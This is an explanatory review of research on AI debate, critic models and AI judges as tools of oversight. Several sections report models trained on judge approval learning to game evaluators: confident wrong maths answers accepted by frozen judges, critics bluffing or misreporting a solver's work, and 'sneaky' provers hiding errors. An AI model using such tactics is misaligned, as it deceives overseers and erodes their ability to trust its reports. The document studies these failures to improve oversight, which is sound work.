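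### Checking criticism instead of believing it

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the others. One was that the critic had to be better at classifying solutions than the judge was when given only the solution. In the two failures, the critic and the judge were about equally good, so the critic's input could do little to improve the judge's accuracy.

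It wasn't enough that models are better at checking than at solving. That was true in all five pairings, including the failures.

The judge also had to treat the criticism as a claim to check. One programming problem required building a tree from n points whose branch sizes added up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, or 5 for three points, but the program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases, added one easy case of its own and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried three points with a total of 3, and saw the program fail.

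The judge gpt-oss-20B handled a similar objection differently. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1, and the critic named that exact input. The judge replied with a neat table that listed a special rule for 0 and an output of 1. Although the program had no such rule, the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

A judge that runs the example can reject a fluent falsehood or accept a clumsy but correct objection, but one that only summarises what each side said has to choose between unchecked claims, and the quality of the writing is one of the few differences it can detect. This is an inference, because Elasky and colleagues didn't vary the writing, but it fits the results on length, where style had the most influence when the judge had little other evidence.

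More discussion added very little. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A second independent consultant didn't produce a reliable gain either in the two pairings where the researchers tried one. Laddha and colleagues had small judges criticise one another's verdicts and found that the discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration they tested.

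The two conditions are only a hypothesis, because they are based on just five pairings. The pairings that met one condition also met the other, and they were the most capable pairings, so general ability could explain the pattern. The researchers also used Claude Opus to label whether a judge had done its own checking, and no person had yet verified those labels.

The gain also depends on the set-up. With a simpler judge prompt, the 14.0-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller model as judge, the gain was 3.3 points with the original prompt and a non-significant 1.9 points with the simpler one. The smaller gains with this judge fit the hypothesis that stronger judges need the critic less.

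Critics can mislead judges too. They objected to correct solutions in 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzle debates, but in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates. In one case, a critic stepped through a correct program, forgot to update a counter and said the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same account. The critic's step-by-step working would look convincing to a judge that didn't trace the program itself, and none of these judges could run the code.

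## What happens when models are trained to convince a judge

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments sometimes misled their judges, but only through ordinary mistakes, because nobody had trained them to persuade those judges. A model rewarded for a judge's approval will produce more of whatever won that approval, whether a correct answer or an authoritative tone. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by picking the best of several drafts, which can only select from what a model already writes. But training can also strengthen habits that the model rarely showed at first.

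### What the reward pays for

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and is rewarded for each answer a judge accepts. It can learn to solve only 60 of the questions. The judge accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Once the model has solved all 60, the judge accepts 57 of those answers, so more convincing writing can gain at most three more approvals. On the other 40 questions, it can gain up to 20 more. Almost nine-tenths of the remaining reward therefore comes from making wrong answers more convincing, even though the judge accepts right answers almost twice as often as wrong ones.

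Whether training favours honesty depends on the advantage that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed measuring, which they call the agent score difference, or ASD:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

The two probabilities needn't add up to 1 because the judge gives them in separate conversations. The model argues for the right answer in one conversation and for the wrong answer in the other.

In their example of 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is 0.29. Suppose more training makes the model more convincing, and the probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.90. The judge now assigns right answers a higher probability than before, but the ASD has fallen to 0.05, so the model loses almost nothing by being wrong. If the judge believed everything, the ASD would be 0.

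Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also suggest a formula for how a model would respond to this incentive. The model would argue for the truth with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ASD/β)), where a smaller β means it follows the reward more closely. If β is 0.1 and ASD falls from 0.29 to 0.05, the model would argue for the truth 63% of the time, down from 95%.

They tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems, giving the advocates a calculator that the judge, GPT-4o mini, did not have. Debate had the highest ASD. In a simple imitation of RLHF, where the judge rated an answer after reading one argument for it, the ASD was no higher than when the judge ignored the advocate. The ASD was lower still in consultancy, possibly because talking with the judge gave the consultant more chances to manipulate it. However, the researchers told these models when to be truthful and when to lie, so the experiment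 measured the incentive, not what a model would learn from it.

### More approval without more accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) ran an early test with people. They trained one small model to choose between two answers about a story from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. People then checked outputs from before and after training. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could read the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

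Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the stories, they tried one reward model that imitated Khan and colleagues' human judges and another that imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

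Training hardly changed how often the outputs were right, but evaluators approved more of them:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitation of Khan and colleagues' judges | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

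(The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

These figures also show how the extra approvals were split between right and wrong outputs, since approving a wrong output adds an error and approving a right one removes an error. If the share of right outputs stayed the same, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs in every 100 and no more right ones. For the stories, they approved about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one with the Chatbot Arena reward, and about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones with the other reward. The evaluators had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, rather than just more willing to approve everything, which would have raised both numbers.

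Easier reading can't explain the result for programs, because training made them harder to read. The programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the programs tended to pass. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on programs by the trained model (558 seconds, against 540), so they were not putting in less effort. The trained story model's prose did improve in one sense, because its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable.

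Later work casts doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious bugs in the code. During training, the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to persuade instead. When the critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the bugs fixed and a newer model, training appeared to make the model much more accurate instead of more misleading. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

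The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. But the accident fits the invented example above, because the model learned to persuade when it lacked the information to be right. The critics did not rerun the programming experiment, but its reward came from two easy tests, so it shows the effect of weak checks rather than of learning from people's approval.

### The same pattern with AI judges

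Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, found a similar gap between approval and accuracy without those bugs. Wang trained two small models on grade-school maths, rewarding them when an AI judge thought a solution was correct. The judge saw no reference answer and was frozen, meaning that it did not change during training. These are the results for the smaller model on new problems after 150 training steps:

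| Judge (billions of parameters) | Model's accuracy | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1) | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

By the end of training, at least 66 of every 100 answers were both wrong and accepted by the 3-billion-parameter judge. The largest judge in the table did best, but the share of the model's wrong answers it accepted still rose from 16% to 47%.

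This largest judge accepted a wrong answer from the other model Wang trained, to a problem about children drawing pictures. The model correctly worked out that the children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures and showed the sum, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The solution is easy to read and every step before the last is right, so a judge that evaluates a solution by how its working looks will probably accept it.

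Wang also trained both models on the true answers for the same number of steps. This raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points, whereas training it on a judge's approval brought no detectable gain. Even the true answers didn't clearly help the smaller model, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve. But its fall to 2% accuracy under the weakest judge is hard to attribute to anything other than the judge.

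A stricter judge would accept fewer wrong answers, but models trained with it would also withhold more right ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that judges at their default threshold taught models 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. At a much stricter threshold they taught about one, but the models then withheld 20 to 44 right answers they could have given per 100 new questions. Switching judges might not help much, because judges tended to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, most of the others also rejected it in 61% to 88% of cases, compared with 16% to 36% when the first judge accepted it.

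### Persuasion by the number of facts

A model can also become more persuasive by saying more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their prompts increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models had smaller effects. The effective methods worked by getting models to supply more information, and they also made the models' claims less accurate.

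Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, considers this good news because it means people respond to evidence and argument rather than psychological tricks. When the researchers told models which strategy to use, concentrating on facts and evidence worked better than techniques such as moral reframing. Stafford also points out that inaccuracy itself did not seem to persuade anyone. Models told to be as persuasive as possible regardless of the truth were no more persuasive, so the errors look like a side effect of producing so many claims.

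Suppose a model goes from making 10 claims, 90% of them true, to making 24, 75% of them true. A listener who can check them gets 18 true claims instead of 9 and can discard the rest. The change is less reassuring for oversight, because a judge who can't check the claims and is impressed by their number rewards the model for making six false claims instead of one.

The experiments don't show whether people ended up with more false beliefs, since most political positions are not simply true or false. The participants also heard only one side. An opponent could have challenged the false claims, though answering six claims takes longer than answering one.

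### Training debaters to quote the evidence

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested whether having an opponent changes what a model learns. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to win debates against itself, and another to convince the judge of an assigned answer as a lone consultant. Both argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see.

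At each turn, the model wrote two speeches. The researchers played out the rest of the exchange from both and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to imitate human verdicts. Without that training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of the consultants were defending wrong answers.

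Both copies became more convincing, but only debate training made the judge more accurate:

| | Debater | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model won over the judge | 31% → 67% | 36% → 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | rose by 4 points | no clear change |
| Words quoted from the story | rose by 96% | fell by 70% |

(The debater's win rate is against other versions of itself, so the first row doesn't compare the two roles. The fall in the consultant's quotations was barely significant.)

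The consultant also repeated itself more and more, until 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in the first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that a speech with little evidence looks worse beside one with plenty, so a debater can't get away with repetition as easily.

They then had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Its verdicts on debaters at different stages of training correlated almost perfectly with the original judge's (0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned what appealed to one judge, while the debaters had learned more widely convincing techniques, such as quoting the story.

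Most of debate's improvement over a single consultant came from letting the judge compare the two sides' evidence, and little came from rebuttal. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 72% when it rated a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers combined the ratings, 75% when it read both consultants side by side, and 77% with debate. The consultants never saw each other's speeches, so seven of the nine points came without any rebuttal. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, were also as accurate as two-round debates.

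### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

When the judge can already see everything, debaters have no hidden story to quote, so debate depends more on criticism. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Several of them had also worked there on the 2024 comparison of weak judges.

A model acting as solver receives a competition maths problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The same model, with different instructions, then acts as critic and writes a short critique, usually of at most 100 words. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that is not trained. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes that the answer is right, and the critic's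 is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes are for the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training then uses these rewards to update the model in both roles. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure results.

For comparison, they trained the solver without a critic. The judge's approval kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and use other tactics unrelated to the mathematics. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the solver's reasoning.

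To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts the right solutions the judge accepts, FN the right ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts, and TN the wrong ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and one who guesses scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 65 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.66. If the solver becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the score drops to 0.20, even though the judge now accepts nearly every right solution.

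This score fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one, and accuracy with the critic remained near its peak of 74.7%. That compares with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the solver on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

The gain of two percentage points is modest and comes from only four training runs with a critic and three without. The researchers estimate that debate almost certainly had the higher peak, but they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the estimate overconfident. They consider the lasting accuracy more important. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

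Simply giving the judge a second text to compare did not have this effect. In a preliminary experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, and the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than before. Neither solution included a critique of the other, and the judge often chose for reasons unrelated to correctness. Reading texts side by side had helped the judge in Arnesen and colleagues' study, but those texts contained quotations from a story the judge couldn't otherwise see, and the consultants weren't trained on the comparison.

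### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

A critic can exploit the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. The researchers think debate training will usually end this way unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic was already using more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Word limits also leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error.

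The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it earned no reward for conceding, so by the end of training it rarely conceded. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. The solver also learned to ignore instructions that conflicted with its rewards. When the researchers told it to give wrong final answers, it still reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

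The judge's own ability mattered a great deal. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning in private and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly work through a problem itself. The critic then learned to bluff, for example by misreporting what the solver had written, and often fooled the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Yet the solver's replies became emphatic and accusatory. The extra round seems to have helped by drawing the judge's attention back to the mathematics rather than by making either side more honest.

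Lack of knowledge only partly explains the critic's difficulty. Kenton and colleagues found that it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when trained directly on that task, but improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A critic may therefore recognise an error and still struggle to convince a weak judge, perhaps because the judge rarely changes its verdict or its verdicts are too erratic to learn from.

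Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to make spurious objections that the judge accepted.

A solver can learn from a judge whose verdicts are becoming less accurate. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 80% of the time. The critic then learns to attack every solution, and acceptance falls to 40% for right solutions and 5% for wrong ones. The judge is then correct only 51% of the time, but the gap in acceptance between right and wrong solutions has grown from 30 points to 35, and the ASD has risen from 0.41 to 2.08. Training therefore rewards the solver for being right at least as strongly as before, even though the judge's verdicts are too unreliable to trust.

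This would be acceptable if developers kept only the solver after training, but dangerous if they also used the debate to decide which answers to trust. The incentive to answer correctly would also disappear if false objections worked equally well against every solution, because right and wrong answers would then earn the same reward.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results of these two experiments may differ partly because the critics had real errors to report at different rates. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, which were easier. If 95% of solutions are right, only 5 in 100 contain a real error, and a critic can win more often than that only by inventing errors. If 70% are right, 30 in 100 contain a real error. Kenton and colleagues also used harder problems, more capable models and word limits,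 so nobody can yet say how much each difference contributed.

The judge's behaviour probably matters as much. Elasky and colleagues hypothesised that debate helps when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the main experiment with a critic, Kenton and colleagues' judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step. The weakened judge couldn't do this, and bluffing worked. Training can change whether these conditions hold. The critic becomes more capable, which should help, but it also learns which claims the judge fails to check.

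Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting for stronger critiques added little. In Kenton and colleagues' own preliminary experiments, however, training a solver against a critic that did not learn was no better than training it without a critic.

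A likely reason is that selection starts over with each question, while a trained model keeps its habits across questions. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they used only a fifth of their training problems. A solver trained on true answers then earned much less reward on new problems than on its training problems, and this gap was smaller for a solver trained on the judge's approval. They suggest that mathematical skill is often specific to a type of problem, while a way of convincing the judge can work on nearly all of them. A solver trained against the same fixed critic thousands of times could learn a style that gets past both the critic and the judge. Picking the best of a few dozen drafts would seldom reveal such a style.

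All the experiments with solvers and critics used tasks with checkable answers. In mathematics, a judge who suspects a bluff can redo the calculation. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise on subjective tasks. Developers most need a judge's opinion on those tasks, because there is no answer key to train on.

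## Ways to stop style from deciding the verdict

Developers who have no answer key need other ways to keep a judge from approving answers because they read well. They can change the text before the judge sees it, correct the scores afterwards, or help the judge. A remedy should make the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but one that only makes the judge more distrustful of all answers can easily be mistaken for a success.

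### Lower trust and better judgement

Take the judge from the worked example, who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Suppose researchers warn some of these judges that AI arguments can mislead, and give others a tool for checking the claims. In this invented example, half the claims are true:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
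| No help | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.79 |
| Warning | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.79 |
| Checking tool | 80% | 20% | 80% | 2.77 |

The warning and the tool both halve belief in false claims, so they would look equally good in an experiment with only false claims. But the warning also doubles the number of true claims that judges reject and leaves their accuracy unchanged, so it has changed their response bias without changing their discernment.

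Removing style could backfire. Clear writing makes a text easier to believe, but it also makes mistakes easier to find. If a remedy makes arguments harder to follow, judges may trust them less and still catch fewer errors.

### Solutions that are easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed how much unclear writing can hurt people's ability to check answers. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they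 did judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier that took about a thousandth as much computing power to train. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers. The prover then learns to convince the verifier, earning reward for convincing solutions that are correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, so a trick that worked once tends to stop working.

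In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one has no arithmetic errors but multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's, so it gives the father's age as 75 instead of 45. Both are easy to read, but a reader can find the later error only by checking the solution against the question.

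In the main human test, 75 people gave 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so nobody could score well by accepting everything. As the game went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they judged them as well as the original model's solutions, although the model had become much better at maths. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training on right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

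The wrong solutions in that test were the helpful prover's unintended errors. Only a smaller pilot showed people sneaky solutions. Its ten participants became less accurate in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. The method is therefore better supported for catching mistakes than deception. It also requires training problems with known answers.

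Style can also mislead the verifier. In early rounds, a very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by their surface features. Since most helpful solutions were right, a verifier could do well by recognising the helpful style without checking any maths. The two styles became hard to tell apart in later rounds under the most successful reward scheme, but they stayed distinct under another scheme, where the game worked less well.

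Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a separate "translator" rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. On grade-school maths, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game. The models were small and old. Kim and Lee suggest that the model trained in the ordinary game may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

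Developers can't just ask for shorter solutions, because a terse text can leave out a step that a weaker reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the beginnings of stronger models' reasoning and measured how often they could then reach the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 strong models, gpt-oss-120B, ranked 11th on this measure. Gemma-3-12B wrote the least, about 690 tokens (word fragments) per problem, and ranked seventh, while a model that wrote about eight times as much ranked second. The rankings gave some indication of how well weak models could check the reasoning in maths and logic, but less on questions that depended on facts.

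Another approach is to train models to make claims a checker can compare with a record. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) does this for questions about charts.

### Putting both sides in the same style

If one debater writes better than the other, a third model could rewrite both arguments in the same plain style, so that the judge would compare their content. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested a similar idea on consumers' complaints about financial companies. AI models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, which suggested writers of different ages, locations, education levels and social classes. Other AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

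GPT-4o-mini was slightly more generous to complaints whose writers sounded educated or well-off. When the same model first rewrote every complaint in a plain, polite, chronological style, the education gap shrank by 94% and the class gap by 87%. To see whether decisions still depended on the facts, Priest compared complaints edited to include a documented bank error with complaints edited to blame the customer. After the rewriting, the difference in decisions was still 96% to 102% of its original size. A good remedy should reduce the influence of style in this way without weakening the influence of the facts.

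The original gaps in how often customers got money were tiny, though, at no more than half a percentage point. The rewriting also reversed two of the gaps in a second AI system, and it didn't stop different versions of the same complaint from getting different decisions. One AI auditor found that 3.3% of the rewrites it checked had changed a fact that could matter, and another found 11.7%. In a debate, a rewriter that drops a qualification or repairs a faulty step could change which side deserves to win.

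Other tests suggest that style explains only part of AI judges' errors. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured how much AI judges favoured their own answers. Rewriting both models' answers in the same "attractive" style lowered one small Llama model's bias score from 18.7% to 7.2%, but didn't remove the bias. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that an AI judge had seriously misgraded and put them in a standard format. The judge still made serious errors on 88.9% of them.

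No published experiment seems to have rewritten both sides of a debate for human judges, so as a remedy for oversight this remains untested.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Good calibration would correct the overconfidence Sun and colleagues measured, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge can pick out the wrong answers.

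Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right and gives 75% confidence for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a judge tell which 25 answers are wrong. Now suppose it gives 95% confidence for 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 45% for the other 40, of which 18 are right. It is still perfectly calibrated, but a judge who accepts only the 95% answers accepts 76% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones.

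Rewording explanations to reflect the model's uncertainty helped in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. But a debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to sound certain. Prover-estimator debate deals with this by making the estimator's reward depend on the probabilities it gives. It is unclear whether anyone has trained competing debaters to word their confidence honestly and tested them on human judges.

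Debate may also help people who rely on a verdict decide how far to trust it. Rahman and colleagues found that debate brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy, whereas consultancy tended to raise it whether or not the judges were right.

### Correcting the score for style

Public rankings of chatbots let people vote between two anonymous answers, and then correct the results statistically for style. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena explained its method. The usual calculation gives each model a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two models. Style correction adds a term for the difference in style:

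log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γz

Here z measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes.

In an invented example, model A is terse and model B is long-winded. When their answers are about the same length (z = 0), A wins 60% of the votes, which is 0.41 in log-odds. When B's answer is much longer (z = −1), A wins only 45%, or −0.20. The regression therefore gives A an advantage of 0.41 and sets γ at 0.61. If B writes the longer answer in 80% of contests, A wins only 48% of the votes overall and ranks below B. With style held equal, A would win 60% and rank above B. The real calculation makes this adjustment for all the models at once.

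Length had the largest effect in Chatbot Arena, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for lists, headers and bold type. The style correction lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the corrected ranking has been the default view since May 2025, and found length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394 in two stages of its own voting. Developers would probably have to estimate the effect again for each new group of judges and tasks.

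Voters may prefer a long answer for its length or because it covers something the short one left out, and the regression can't separate these two reasons. In the invented example, B may have written more on the questions that needed it, in which case the correction would take away credit B had earned.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for signs that corrected rankings are better, using 137,293 votes from a French government site that compares chatbots. Correcting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and one of them, gpt-oss-120B, fell 48. The ranking's correlation with a broad index of models' abilities was 0.72 before correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting alone and 0.64 after the full correction. Correcting for formatting alone made no statistically significant difference, so there is no evidence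 that it brought the ranking closer to ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, and say that only an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed could separate bias from quality.

Even a perfect correction of this kind works on averages. It can improve a ranking based on thousands of votes, but it doesn't show the judge of a single debate where the error is. And if developers used corrected scores as a training reward, models could learn stylistic habits that the formula doesn't measure. Ranking formulas have already had to expand, as when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone.

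### Checklists, instructions and training for judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a paper by Brown University researchers, suggests asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. The researchers haven't tested this, but they cite courtroom research in which such aids made different judges' decisions more alike. Judges who follow the same checklist can still make the same mistake, so agreement among them doesn't show that they are right.

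Soumik tested a checklist on AI judges. The judges scored answers on five criteria, reasoning step by step, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie. This raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller, non-significant gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But people's preferences also depend partly on style, so closer agreement with them is weak evidence of better judgment.

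General warnings about persuasive language may miss much of the problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges that handle images as well as text evaluated answers with and without explanations. A plain explanation lowered their rate of rejecting wrong answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. A judge watching for emphatic prose would have little reason to suspect the plain version. After seeing a plausible explanation, the judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect", compared with only 10% when the explanation gave no real support. One easy precaution would be to have judges record a verdict before they read the explanation, and look again at any answer where the explanation changes their mind.

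Telling judges to check particular claims fits better with Elasky and colleagues' finding that critics helped judges who tested the critics' objections. The researchers propose auditing the critic and the judge before developers rely on them. But they only observed which judges checked claims, and didn't show that telling a judge to check makes it do so.

Training on deceptive examples has worked for some AI judges. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, attackers needed more training to fool the verifier in later rounds. After the first round, none of the attacks tested succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth the size of the prover, though verifiers a thousandth its size stayed vulnerable for several more rounds. The evidence for people is weaker. Jones and colleagues' students learned to distrust a bad adviser only when someone told them the right answers, and they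 learned about that one adviser, not how to spot a bad argument. A course for human judges would need to include sound arguments that read as well as the deceptive ones, or it might only teach people to reject more arguments, sound or not.
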